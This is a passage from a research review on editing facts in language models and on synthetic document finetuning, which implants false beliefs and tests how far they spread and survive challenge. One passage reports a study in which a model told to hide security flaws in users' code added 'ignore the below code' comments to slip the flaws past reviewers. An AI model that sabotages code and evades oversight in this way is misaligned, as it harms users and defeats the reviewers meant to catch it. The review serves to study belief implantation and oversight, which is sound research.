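So erasing the old fact helped, though it slightly harmed neighbouring facts. The improvement on GPT-2 XL was much smaller, from 10.3 to 12.0 per cent. Pushing the old object further down the ranking kept reducing old answers but did not produce more correct ones. The comparison with ROME is also not quite like for like, because KELE edited layer 12 of GPT-J on these questions, while ROME apparently kept its usual layer 5. Depth alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since moving a plain ROME edit to layer 10 or 15 lowered average accuracy in the January 2026 study.

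Competition from the old fact can explain only some of the failures. With KELE, GPT-J still got 76 per cent of the questions wrong, but it gave the old answer to only 13 per cent of all the questions.

### Gradient similarity

Layer order explains failures on chains of facts. It explains less about questions that name the edited subject, such as which language Leonardo DiCaprio speaks after an edit makes him a Syrian citizen. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* that an edit spreads to a related fact if the edited fact and the related fact depend on the same weights in similar ways.

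They measured this with gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability is a list with one number for each weight, showing how fast the probability would rise if that weight increased slightly. For an edited fact x and a related fact y, with questions *q* and answers *a*, their measure GradSim is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

GradSim(x, y) = (g_x · g_y) / (‖g_x‖ ‖g_y‖), where g_x = ∇P(a_x | q_x) and g_y = ∇P(a_y | q_y).

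It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposed.

Consider a model with only two weights, in which the edited fact has the gradient (3, 4). Increasing the weights by (0.003, 0.004), a small step along that gradient, raises the probability of the edited fact by about 3 × 0.003 + 4 × 0.004 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. The same step has these effects on three other facts:

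| Gradient of the other fact | GradSim | Change in its probability |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 24 / 25 = 0.96 | +2.4 points |
| (4, −3) | 0 | none |
| (−4, −3) | −0.96 | −2.4 points |

The calculation does not depend on what the facts mean. The step would raise the probability of the first fact whether that fact follows from the edit, is unrelated to it or contradicts it. Real edits are larger than this step and do not simply follow the gradient, so the measure can only approximate their effects.

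Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 with ROME and MEMIT, using mainly popular facts from RippleEdits. They measured propagation to each related fact in three ways: the share of 50 sampled answers that contained the right name, the gain in the log-probability of the right answer, and that gain divided by the gain for the edited fact itself. GradSim correlated positively with propagation across both models and both methods, with a coefficient as high as 0.85.

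A correlation of 0.85 is strong, but it is the highest value, not a typical one. The results also formed two clusters, probably because some edits had worked and others had failed. Such clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within either one.

For facts that should have stayed the same, the researchers found no significant correlation. They took this as a sign that GradSim is relevant only where knowledge should change. But GradSim doesn't take into account which facts should change, so the difference needs another explanation. It may arise because the researchers recorded whether the right answer became more or less probable. If an edit makes the right answer more probable for some of these facts and less probable for others, the changes could cancel out, even if GradSim predicts their size.

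### Negation, repetition and other languages

Qin and colleagues also examined three kinds of error that are hard to explain if edits spread by logic. The first is negation. After the edit to DiCaprio's citizenship, both models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The statement and its negation had very similar gradients, and the edit raised the probabilities of both almost in proportion.

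In the second case, called over-ripple, the model repeats the new object in answer to a different question. It gives "Syria" as DiCaprio's language instead of Arabic. The gradient for the edited fact was much more similar to the gradient for "Syria" as an answer to the language question than to the one for "Arabic". This resembles the Eiffel Tower error. The edit has spread to the related question but produced the wrong answer, which a benchmark could easily record as a failure to spread.

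In the third case, the researchers edited Baichuan, a bilingual model, in either Chinese or English and then asked about the same fact in the other language. The model seldom gave the new answer, and most GradSim values were close to zero. The Chinese and English versions of a fact seem to depend on largely separate weights in this model.

The paper's abstract associates all three failures with very low GradSim. That fits the third case and partly fits the second, where the right answer had a lower GradSim than the wrong one, but it does not fit negation, where GradSim was very high. In all three cases, gradient similarity predicted the edit's effects better than logic did. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only a correlation, not that shared weights cause the spread.

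### Predicting side effects from overlapping representations

GradSim requires computing a gradient as large as the model for every fact. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) introduced CLaRE, a measure that took about a third of the time to compute. To compare two facts, CLaRE takes the activation at the last token of each fact's subject, in the last of the layers that causal tracing associates with facts, and computes the cosine between the two activations.

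For each model, the researchers tested 1,000 pairs of facts, one edited and one unedited, drawn from a set of 11,427 facts, many of them unrelated to each other. They measured how much the edit changed the log-probability of the unedited fact's original answer, counting rises and falls alike. The table shows how well each measure ranked the pairs by the size of this change, with 1 being a perfect ranking.

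| Model | Measure | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GradSim | 0.544 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| GPT-2 XL | CLaRE | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.753 |
| GPT-J | GradSim | 0.509 | 0.582 | 0.547 |
| GPT-J | CLaRE | 0.797 | 0.838 | 0.805 |
| Llama-3-8B | GradSim | 0.308 | 0.471 | 0.339 |
| Llama-3-8B | CLaRE | 0.706 | 0.772 | 0.697 |

Across all models, editing methods and measures of change, CLaRE's correlations were on average 62.2 per cent higher than GradSim's. ROME's formula would roughly predict this, because an edit affects other inputs through the overlap of their keys, and the model computes those keys from activations much like the ones CLaRE compares. GradSim uses every weight in the model, including the many that an edit doesn't change.

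The correlations may be inflated because the researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of disturbance sizes, which tends to raise correlations. For Llama-3-8B, another analysis in the same paper gives correlations of 0.62 to 0.71 with the overall shift in the model's output scores, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 in the main comparison. CLaRE predicts only how much an answer will shift, not whether the shift is a correct update or damage.

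Many of the overlaps have no obvious factual basis. In GPT-J, the statement that Kate Winslet is a British citizen had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts. In one cluster of 1,149 closely overlapping facts, 87.9 per cent of the links joined facts about different people or things. A test that checks only an edited subject's neighbours in Wikidata would miss most of these overlaps.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported, in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, that even the best editing method they tested severely affected 16.5 per cent of unrelated facts. They concluded that edits mostly disturb facts whose representations resemble the edited one, but their results for ROME support this only weakly. They measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model gives a text less probability. After 200 edits to closely connected facts,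 the change was 226.5 for direct neighbours in the knowledge graph and 229.2 for facts with no connection to the edits. When they linked facts by similarity instead, the change was smaller for the nearest facts (204.3) than for unconnected ones (230.5). After that many edits, ROME seems to have damaged the model generally, regardless of how facts were related to the edits. Retraining the model on the facts that had changed most reduced the side effects by 54.75 per cent relative to the best existing method.

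Huang and colleagues measured wanted and unwanted spread separately, sorting edits to GPT-J into thirds by how closely they overlapped with nearby facts. Facts that should stay the same were damaged more when their keys were more similar to the edited key, and damage was clearly greater where these facts were crowded together. Facts that should change took their new values most often when their keys were moderately similar to the edited key. They could take them less often when the keys were very similar, because one matrix then has to return different values for almost the same key. Gradient similarity was associated with more propagation under most editing methods, consistent with Qin and colleagues' results, and more weakly with damage. These results are also correlational.

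Results from the JNO editing method give some evidence that overlap can also be used to limit the damage from edits. On Llama-3-8B, relation specificity fell from 72.4 to 56.1 per cent when JNO's penalty on changes to facts that overlap with protected neighbours was removed, while logical generalisation barely changed, from 72.1 to 70.8. Removing only the penalty on very different values for similar keys lowered logical generalisation to 61.2 per cent and relation specificity only to 68.3.

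JNO still needs a list of the facts that should change, and that list cannot be derived from overlap. Huang and colleagues point out that two edited models can agree on every fact in such a list and still disagree on a consequence outside it. A model that gets the listed consequences right may therefore still get others wrong.

### Storage and logical consequence

Under both explanations, an edit changes an answer when the model computes that answer using the altered weights, with a key similar to the edited one. Layer order may be a special case of gradient similarity. If a direct question about Spain's capital depended only on one early weight, and the Picasso question only on one late weight, their gradients would be (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of zero, even though both questions require the same fact. Comparing GradSim for first-step and second-step questions would be a simple test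 of this.

Whether one fact logically follows from another seems to affect the spread of an edit only indirectly. Facts that follow from one another often appear together in text, so training may lead the model to store them in overlapping weights. That could be why gradient similarity predicts propagation as well as it does. Where the overlap in weights didn't match the logical relationship, as with a negated sentence or a translation, the edits spread according to the overlap.

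An edit can change one answer but leave related answers the same because it changed only one of several routes to a fact. If a model still names Madrid as the capital of Picasso's country after the edit, it has connected Picasso to Spain and Spain to Madrid, but through weights the edit did not change. A better test of how the model's facts are connected would train the falsehood into it through many different texts, without choosing in advance which layers should store it.

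## Synthetic documents: how far an implanted fact spreads

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) implants a false fact by training a model on tens of thousands of varied texts, rather than by calculating a change to chosen weights. If weight edits produce isolated answers because they change only one of the ways a model retrieves a fact, SDF should produce fewer isolated answers. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out the version that later studies have built on. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

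### From one description to 40,000 documents

The process starts with the universe context, a description of a world in which the false fact is true. One six-paragraph context used by Slocum and colleagues claims that financial traders unconsciously place their orders at prices that follow ratios from the Fibonacci number sequence. It calls the effect Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring and names an invented discoverer, Dr Elena Marconi. It also cites a study of 14 million trades, a brain-imaging experiment, and a hedge fund whose predictions became 23 per cent more accurate once it took the effect into account.

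A language model then turns the context into training text. Wang and colleagues first reduce the context to a list of key facts. For each key fact, the model lists types of document that might mention it, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It plans documents of each type, writes several versions of each plan, and finally criticises and rewrites every document. It receives the whole universe context at each step so that the documents agree with one another.

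The rewriting matters less than the team first thought. They originally reported that it made a drastic difference and, for some facts, determined whether the implant worked. In June 2025 they added a correction. A bug had kept the universe context from the model writing the first drafts, so some drafts contradicted it, and rewriting had mostly repaired that damage. With the bug fixed, the benefit was modest. Slocum and colleagues later found that one round of rewriting helped, but a second did nothing or made things slightly worse.

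The last step is finetuning, in which the model trains on the documents the same way it learned from its original training text, by predicting each token from the ones before. A typical document has about 500 tokens, so 40,000 of them come to 20 million tokens. Generating that many cost Slocum and colleagues about $80 per fact with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, or $16 with an OpenAI model.

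Slocum and colleagues mixed the synthetic documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages and began each synthetic document with a short tag that the model reads but does not learn to produce. Without these additions, a finetuned model tends to bring up the implanted fact in conversations that have little to do with it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that adding web text or using fewer documents weakens this bias but also affects how far the model accepts the fact.

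### The first twelve facts

Wang and colleagues implanted twelve falsehoods, four in each of three groups. The first group concerned events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its original training text ends. One was that the singer Liam Payne survived the night in October 2024 when he in fact died. The second group concerned events shortly before the cutoff, such as a Delaware judge upholding Elon Musk's Tesla pay package, which she had in fact struck down. The third group, which the team called egregious falsehoods, included the cake-baking tips, inverse-cube gravity, a new dwarf planet discovered in 2024, and the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are.

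Their main experiments used Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they repeated them on Llama 3.3 70B, a reasoning version of Llama, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They measured belief in four ways. One multiple-choice test covered details of the false story, and another offered the true and false versions as options. In an open-ended test, the model answered a question about the topic and a second model judged the answer. In the last and hardest test, the model read both the true and false universe contexts and had to reason about which was more likely.

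On the first three tests, finetuned models favoured the false version in every group. In the side-by-side comparison, their scores fell steadily as the facts became less plausible, and the models often recognised the truth for the most egregious ones. Haiku, for example, used inverse-cube gravity to solve a physics problem but then rejected it in this comparison. Llama later did much the same in Slocum and colleagues' study.

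A high belief rate for the after-cutoff facts may owe a good deal to what the model would have guessed anyway. The researchers chose newsworthy events, which tend to be surprising, so even the unmodified models sometimes rated the false version as more likely. The scores also exclude refusals, and the models declined to answer open-ended questions about recent events around 50 per cent of the time before finetuning and 20 per cent after.

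Putting the false universe context in the system prompt (the instructions a model reads before a conversation) worked at least as well as SDF for plausible facts but much worse for egregious ones. The researchers also compared synthetic documents with genuine news about events after the cutoff, training on the same number of tokens of each. The synthetic documents taught these events about as well as the news did.

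Only one of the team's demonstrations shows a planted fact changing how a model pursues its own goals. They instructed a model to hide security flaws in the code it wrote for users, and implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model sometimes added such comments, which would help an overseer find the flaws. Yet it scored near zero on the side-by-side comparison for this fact, meaning it almost always recognised the claim as false when asked directly. A false fact can therefore guide behaviour that nobody asked about even when the model rejects it on inspection, whereas weight edits tend to change only isolated answers. Stating the claim in the system prompt had the same effect, so SDF was not essential here.

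### Three tests of spread

Most of these measurements cover the implanted fact itself. Slocum and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, designed tests of what follows from the fact. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B and divided them into four plausibility classes.

| Class | Example | Conflict with what the model knows |
|---|---|---|
| After-cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025 | None in the training text |
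| Before-cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Contradicts news reports, but not basic knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible, but wrong on technical grounds |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |

The researchers compared three ways of implanting each fact: SDF, prompting, and AlphaEdit. SDF used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that did best on the side-by-side comparison.

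Each kind of test is further removed from the fact than the one before. In downstream tasks, the model does a piece of work in which the fact would matter, like the cake recipe or the oven code. In causal implications, it answers a question about a consequence of the fact, without the fact being mentioned. In Fermi estimates, it roughly calculates a quantity that would be different if the fact were true.

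For the Fibonacci claim, the downstream task was to improve a trading algorithm that predicted price movements poorly. The SDF model proposed building the anchoring effect into the algorithm, cited Dr Marconi's research, and wrote code with the three Fibonacci ratios from the universe context. The model edited with AlphaEdit designed an alert system instead. It also used Fibonacci price levels, which real traders draw on their charts, but did not mention an unconscious preference for them.

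The question about causal implications came from a university committee deciding whether finance students should take courses in psychology and neuroscience. The SDF and prompted models both recommended the courses and gave the anchoring effect as a reason. The AlphaEdit model set out arguments for each side and suggested a compromise.

The Fermi question was how much tuition revenue graduate programmes combining psychology with quantitative finance bring in each year in the north-eastern United States. If traders behaved as the context describes, demand for such programmes should be higher.

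| Method | Programmes | Students in each | Annual tuition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDF | 14 | 68 | $64,350 | $66.0 million |
| System prompt | 23 | 20 | $50,000 | $23.0 million |
| AlphaEdit | 17 | 25 | $55,000 | $23.4 million |

The SDF figure also includes a reduction for students who drop out and an extra $12.7 million from research partnerships.

Across all 24 facts, models given the implanted claim through SDF or prompting applied it in all three kinds of test, while models edited with AlphaEdit largely did not. In the downstream tasks, Slocum and colleagues report high belief rates for SDF and prompted models in every class except egregious facts. They find SDF's success here notable because a request to debug software looks nothing like the articles and textbooks the model trained on. Some implanted facts also affected answers to distantly related questions. For example,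 a model trained on the inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

The SDF facts also carried over to other languages. The training documents were all in English, but belief rates stayed the same when the researchers asked their open-ended questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. By contrast, when the bilingual Baichuan model's weights were edited to add a fact in one language, the fact seldom appeared in the other.

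### How much of this is inference?

The belief rate on Fermi estimates can mislead because the judge considers each answer as a whole, so an answer may count as belief just for mentioning the implanted theory. In the tuition example, the prompted model named the anchoring effect as a reason for growing demand and then arrived at almost the same figure as the AlphaEdit model, which had not used the theory. The SDF model's figure was much higher, but these are single answers to a question with a wide range of reasonable guesses, and the universe context doesn't say how many programmes there should be. A stricter test would repeat each estimate many times and check whether the numbers moved in the direction the false fact implies.

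Some of the answers may be repetition, as with the baking time in the cake documents. The Fibonacci context includes the claim that trading firms now build the effect into their algorithms, so the SDF model could complete the trading task largely by recalling its training documents. Its answers repeat many details of the context, including the 14 million trades and the 23 per cent improvement. The curriculum and tuition questions are further from anything in the context, but the training documents may well cover finance courses too, since a model was asked to plan thousands of them about such a world.

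In that case, the model that wrote the documents did the reasoning, and the finetuned model learned the results. ChainEdit similarly derived an edit's consequences from rules and inserted them separately. This hardly matters to someone who wants to implant a usable belief, but it does matter to anyone asking whether facts inside a model are so connected that changing one alters its neighbours.

Even so, copying cannot easily explain everything. The model has to recognise that the implanted fact is relevant to a question about bakery budgets or finance courses, although the question doesn't mention it. After weight edits, models often failed to use a new fact even when the question named its subject.

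### Why AlphaEdit did badly

Every clause of a universe context had to become a separate subject-relation-object sentence before AlphaEdit could insert it. Slocum and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the false claim that a 2022 abortion amendment passed a referendum in Kansas by 52 per cent to 48. The sentence "the amendment passed by 52%-48%" has no link to Kansas or the rest of the story. Adding the year, the state and the subject of the vote makes the edit imprecise, because the key comes from the subject's last token, whose activation also carries information about everything earlier in the sentence. The edit then attaches the new value to a key that mixes the subject with the text before it, and a later question about the amendment may not produce a similar enough key.

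The edits often implanted one aspect or consequence of a false fact without producing a coherent story. A universe context also makes many claims about the same subject, which probably makes them harder to implant, though the researchers do not test this. The keys for these claims will be nearly alike, and Huang and colleagues found that edits can succeed less often when facts have very similar keys.

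The comparison may be unfair to AlphaEdit, which was designed for facts like "the capital of France is Rome". Here it had to insert a story with a cast of characters and a causal mechanism as a list of disconnected statements, while SDF had 20 million tokens to explain it. The researchers did try to help AlphaEdit. They experimented with prompts that produced short, self-contained sentences, and they inserted many different wordings of each claim. The extra wordings brought no consistent improvement, so AlphaEdit did not fail simply because it had too few sentences.

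The results therefore show that AlphaEdit is a poor way to implant a detailed false world. They are weaker evidence of how SDF would compare on a fact with no supporting story. A closer comparison would be to train models on documents about Prince's invented sibling or Lou Pearlman's Indian citizenship, then ask them the questions from RippleEdits and MQuAKE.

One further experiment suggests that the size of the change to the weights does not explain the difference between the methods. SDF usually trains adapters of rank 64, which add to each weight matrix a change built from 64 column-and-row products like the single one in ROME. When Slocum and colleagues cut this to rank one, the same rank as a ROME edit, belief was substantially weaker after one pass through the documents but strong again after ten. SDF still changes many matrices, though, while ROME changes only one. Hase and colleagues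 also used trained rank-one changes in their small artificial world, where the dependent facts almost never followed the edit. Their model trained on repetitions of one bare fact, while Llama trained on thousands of varied documents, so the text may matter more than the form of the update. This explanation is only tentative, because the two models also differed greatly in size and in what they already knew.

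### Variety, quantity and prior plausibility

Slocum and colleagues' most informative experiment on training data held the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how varied they were. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. At the other, the researchers used many prompts to generate different kinds of documents. Variety made little difference when they asked the model about the implanted fact directly, but it greatly improved performance on the tests of indirect reasoning.

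Wang and colleagues found half of this pattern earlier. They trained one model on a million tokens of paraphrased universe context and another on a million tokens of more elaborate, revised documents, and the two did about equally well in the side-by-side comparison. Someone who measured only direct belief could reasonably have concluded that the revised documents weren't worth the money.

Slocum and colleagues think that varied documents force the model to connect the fact with much of its existing knowledge. This fits the shared-weights explanation of weight edits. A recipe, a news story and an engineering manual presumably draw on different parts of the model's knowledge, so training on all three would change more of the routes by which a later question might reach the fact. Alternatively, varied documents may simply spell out more of the fact's consequences. The experiment cannot be used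 to separate these explanations, because adding kinds of document increases both the range of contexts and the number of consequences the text is likely to mention.

The number of documents also matters. The researchers trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens. By 10,000, models gave the false answer to most direct questions about subtle and before-cutoff facts, but more documents still helped with egregious facts and on the side-by-side comparison. Sutradhar and Roger used 10,000 documents for each of the 25 single-fact SDF models in their own study.

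For the more plausible facts, a small set of documents repeated many times worked as well as a large set read once, but egregious facts needed a larger variety of documents. When the researchers replaced 40,000 different documents with 2,000 and kept the total amount of training the same, the belief rate on open-ended questions about the "ignore" comment fell from 80 to 50 per cent. These comparisons concern questions about the fact itself, so they don't establish how many documents it takes before a fact affects a distantly related estimate.

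Slocum and colleagues also tested other features of the documents by having Claude improve poor drafts one quality at a time. Making the documents agree better with the universe context and state its claims more directly raised belief substantially, but making them more realistic raised it much less. It made no difference whether the documents credited the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered belief somewhat, though it also made the documents more generic.

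Studies disagree about whether documents are the best format. *From Style to Facts*, a study of Google's Gemini 1.5 models, found that new knowledge generalised much better from questions and answers than from articles. It also found that finetuned models can retain numbers less well than categories, which would make an oven temperature relatively hard to teach. Slocum and colleagues found that invented conversations between a user and an assistant worked as well as documents when the model trained on both sides, but less well when it trained only on the assistant's replies, as is usual. The results may differ because SDF has to displace something the model already holds, whereas teaching new facts often does not.

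Finally, the probability that the model assigned to a false claim before finetuning predicted how well the implant would work. The researchers measured this probability with multiple-choice questions that offered a true and a false option. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating it to the belief rate after SDF, with one point for each of the 24 facts. On most measures the fit had an r² near 0.6, so the prior probability accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between facts. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted the outcome much less well.

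Some of that 60 per cent reflects what the model believed beforehand rather than persuasion. A fact that the unmodified model already rated as likely would have a high belief rate even if SDF had no effect. This applies especially to the after-cutoff facts. Predicting the increase in belief instead of its final level would show more clearly which facts are hard to implant. The plausibility classes are also rough, because the researchers sorted facts by rules of thumb, and facts in the same class can differ a great deal.

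### Reading neighbouring beliefs with a probe

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tested how far false facts spread without relying on a model's written answers. Its author finetuned two small Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on documents for three of the egregious facts from Wang and colleagues: the baking tips (such as using frozen butter), the new dwarf planet, and mathematics that depends on location.

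To measure belief, the author trained a truth probe on simple true and false statements about what Spanish words mean. The probe finds the average activation for true statements and the average for false ones, and takes the difference between them as a direction *w*. For any new statement with activation *x*, it gives

p(true) = σ(*w* · *x*),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. On the 8-billion model, the probe correctly classified 93.5 per cent of statements from other subjects on average.

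For each false fact, the author prepared 20 "downstream" statements that the fact should make more likely without proving them, along with their negations. For the dwarf planet, one downstream statement was that school curricula in the natural sciences had been updated in 2025. The table shows the probe's average reading before and after finetuning.

| False fact | Model | The fact itself | Downstream statements | Their negations |
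|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking tips | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| Baking tips | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Location-dependent mathematics | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
| Location-dependent mathematics | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

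The reading for the implanted fact rose every time. Readings for downstream statements rose for all three facts in the smaller model, but only for the mathematics fact in the larger one. The author concludes that the larger model's changes were more specific to the target. The smaller model's readings also changed on unrelated statements, such as whether sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins, so some of the apparent spread in that model may have been general disturbance.

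The table also suggests a simpler reason for the weak spread in the larger model. After that model was trained on the baking tips, the probe's reading for the tips themselves was still only 0.47, so they may not have taken hold well enough to affect related statements. The reading for the dwarf planet started at 0.85, which left little room for a change that could spread. Location-dependent mathematics is the only fact whose reading rose a lot and ended high, and the readings for its downstream statements rose by 0.16 while those for their negations fell by 0.26. Three facts are too few to establish the pattern.

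The dwarf planet's high starting value also shows that the label "egregious" can be applied loosely. A new dwarf planet would not conflict with basic science, and astronomers do discover such distant objects.

Downstream statements that began low rose more than those that began high, with a rank correlation of −0.67 between the starting value and the change. This doesn't contradict Slocum and colleagues' finding that implausible facts are harder to implant, because the two studies measured different things. An unlikely claim can move further than a likely one and still finish well below it. For example, the baking tips in the larger model gained 0.38 and ended at 0.47, whereas the dwarf planet gained 0.09 and ended at 0.94.

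Some of the movement towards the middle probably reflects a change in how well the probe works rather than a change in the model's beliefs. Finetuning on false facts made simple true and false statements harder to tell apart. In the larger model, the gap between their average readings shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on mathematics problems, which involved no falsehoods, also narrowed the gap to 0.75, though finetuning on dialogues about booking flights left it unchanged. If all readings drift towards the middle, low ones rise and high ones fall, even for statements unrelated to the implanted fact. This drift can't explain why readings rose for the smaller model's downstream statements about baking, which started at 0.48, almost exactly in the middle.

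### When documents change opinions but not actions

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports a less encouraging result. The researchers used SDF with documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis, then tested the models on questions and tasks less and less related to those subjects. The documents changed the sentiment of answers to directly related questions, but did not change answers to loosely related ones or the models' behavior in downstream tasks.

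The same study also trained models on conversations in which one party voiced liberal or conservative opinions. The effect again weakened as questions moved away from politics, but this time it extended to a downstream task, a test of gender bias. The study concludes that training on stated preferences affects a model's actions more readily than training on pretraining-style documents does.

This is in tension with Slocum and colleagues' finding that SDF models use implanted facts in recipes, code and trading algorithms, but the tasks differ. A recipe needs an oven temperature, so a model that has learned 450°F has an obvious place to use it. How a model should act differently after reading about the harms of factory farming depends on what it cares about as well as what it believes. Someone can accept every fact about factory farming and still recommend chicken recipes. On this reading,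 the ICML result concerns the step from belief to preference, and the failure to act doesn't necessarily mean that the documents' factual claims stayed isolated.

Distance from the implanted fact still seems to matter in both studies that test for it directly. The ICML models changed their answers to questions close to the topic but not to more distant ones, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model often changed its reading of the target fact but not of neighbouring facts. Slocum and colleagues found more distant effects in a 70-billion-parameter model, which was trained on facts with detailed supporting stories and asked questions written with those stories in mind.

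## Whether models give up an implanted fact under challenge

A model may use a false fact in recipes and budgets only because nobody has asked whether it is true. Slocum and colleagues therefore challenged Llama 3.3 70B on the same 24 false facts, again comparing SDF, prompting and AlphaEdit. If a model can use its other knowledge to detect a falsehood, it should do so most easily when asked to check.

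### Three kinds of challenge

The tests start from open-ended questions about the implanted fact, such as whether Kansas voters passed or defeated a constitutional amendment on abortion in August 2022. Voters defeated it, with 59 per cent against, but in the implanted story it passed by 52 per cent to 48.

In the first test, the researchers tell the model that it has just been finetuned on something false and ask it to answer from common sense and first principles. In the second, they show it an answer containing the false claim, attribute the answer to another model with some false beliefs, ask what precisely is false, and then repeat the original question. In the third, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet debates the model, spending four turns pointing out contradictions and arguing that the claim is wrong.

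| Challenge | After SDF | After prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about false training | Belief falls slightly | Belief falls substantially |
| Critique of a text | Model usually misses the error | Belief falls substantially |
| Four-turn debate | Model usually keeps the claim | Model often abandons the claim |

The SDF results hold for most after-cutoff, before-cutoff and subtle facts. Egregious facts were much more fragile, especially in the critique test.

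In the Kansas transcripts, despite the warning, the SDF model answered that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48, "according to verified information". The prompted model answered that voters had defeated the amendment, and called it by its real name, "Value Them Both", instead of the invented "Value the Unborn". In the critique test, the prompted model found the error and gave the true figure of 59 per cent. The SDF model made a muddled remark about whether the courts were still blocking a six-week abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed.

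The AlphaEdit model also gave the true result after the warning. But AlphaEdit often failed to implant the story, so the model may have had no false fact to give up.

The debate is a less demanding test than it sounds, at least in the Kansas example. Claude argued that such a narrow margin could hardly have had immediate legal effects. This is a weak argument, because a bare majority of voters is enough to amend the Kansas constitution. The SDF model replied by citing high turnout in rural counties, and Claude did not mention the real result. Both models also repeated a detail from the implanted story about opposition in the suburbs of Camden County. Neither noted that Kansas has no county of that name, which could have cast doubt on the story.

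By the end of its debate, the prompted model conceded that its account was "indeed problematic", but it never said that the amendment had failed. The scoring model might well class this answer as ambiguous and leave it out, so the belief rates may miss some of the doubt that a debate produces.

### Using a law and rejecting it

The clearest case of a belief that depends on the question is the model that calculated with inverse-cube gravity but identified the law as false when asked to critique a text. It had the same knowledge both times. The model can solve a physics problem without considering whether the formula is right, but a request for a critique implies that something in the text is wrong, which gives the model a reason to compare the formula with the inverse-square law it learned originally.

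Because the request assumes an error, a model could also succeed by picking out the least plausible statement in the text. The Kansas model's muddled remark looks like an attempt to name an error when it had found none. Giving the models texts with no errors would show how often they reject true statements under the same pressure. For some facts, models found the falsehood somewhat more often when the researchers said another model had written the text than when they said the model itself had written it.

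Other forms of pressure did little to weaken SDF beliefs. Belief fell slightly when researchers told the model more about how they had altered it. Surrounding a question with up to ten distracting clauses can defeat shallow finetuning, but it did not lower belief here. Making the model reason for longer had a negligible effect.

Sutradhar and Roger tested two further challenges on Qwen3-8B. In one, the question assumed the true fact, so the model had to contradict the question to assert the false one. In the other, a user first asked whether the model was sure, then claimed that authoritative sources disagreed. Models trained with SDF on a single fact kept asserting it more often than models given the fact in their prompt.

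### Contradictions and documents

In the debates, Claude had to find the contradictions itself. In another test, Slocum and colleagues supplied facts about the outside world that conflicted with the implanted claim. SDF models still kept the claim. They often wrote that the matter required "a nuanced understanding", which was vague enough to avoid rejecting either statement.

When a user points out that an implanted false fact conflicts with a model's other knowledge, the model can keep both and generate a made-up explanation that reconciles them. A well-connected store of knowledge may make this easier because it offers more material for such explanations.

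Complete documents were much more effective than arguments. In one test, the researchers made it appear that the model had searched the web and found the true account of the event or theory, and its belief in the implanted fact fell substantially. When they gave an unmodified model the false account in the same way, its belief in the truth fell about as much for most types of fact. An SDF belief therefore seems about as easy to overturn in this way as genuine knowledge.

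That comparison matters because models can also abandon true beliefs under pressure. A model that gives up an implanted claim after four turns of argument might give up a true one just as quickly, so it is hard to know how robust a belief should be without running the same debate about genuine facts.

### Could a model pass by pretending?

In Slocum and colleagues' tests, a model told to pretend backed down under scrutiny, but an independent researcher got a different result when repeating part of Wang and colleagues' earlier SDF study. The researcher finetuned Llama 3.3 70B for three passes over 10,000 documents claiming that honey spoils quickly because of its high sugar content. Honey actually keeps well, partly because of its sugar. The researcher then asked about 50 questions for each of the original study's four measures.

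| Measure | Original study, estimated | Honey model | Unmodified model told to pretend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice without the true answer | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Multiple choice with the true answer | 0.60 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Open-ended questions | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| True and false versions side by side | 0.45 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

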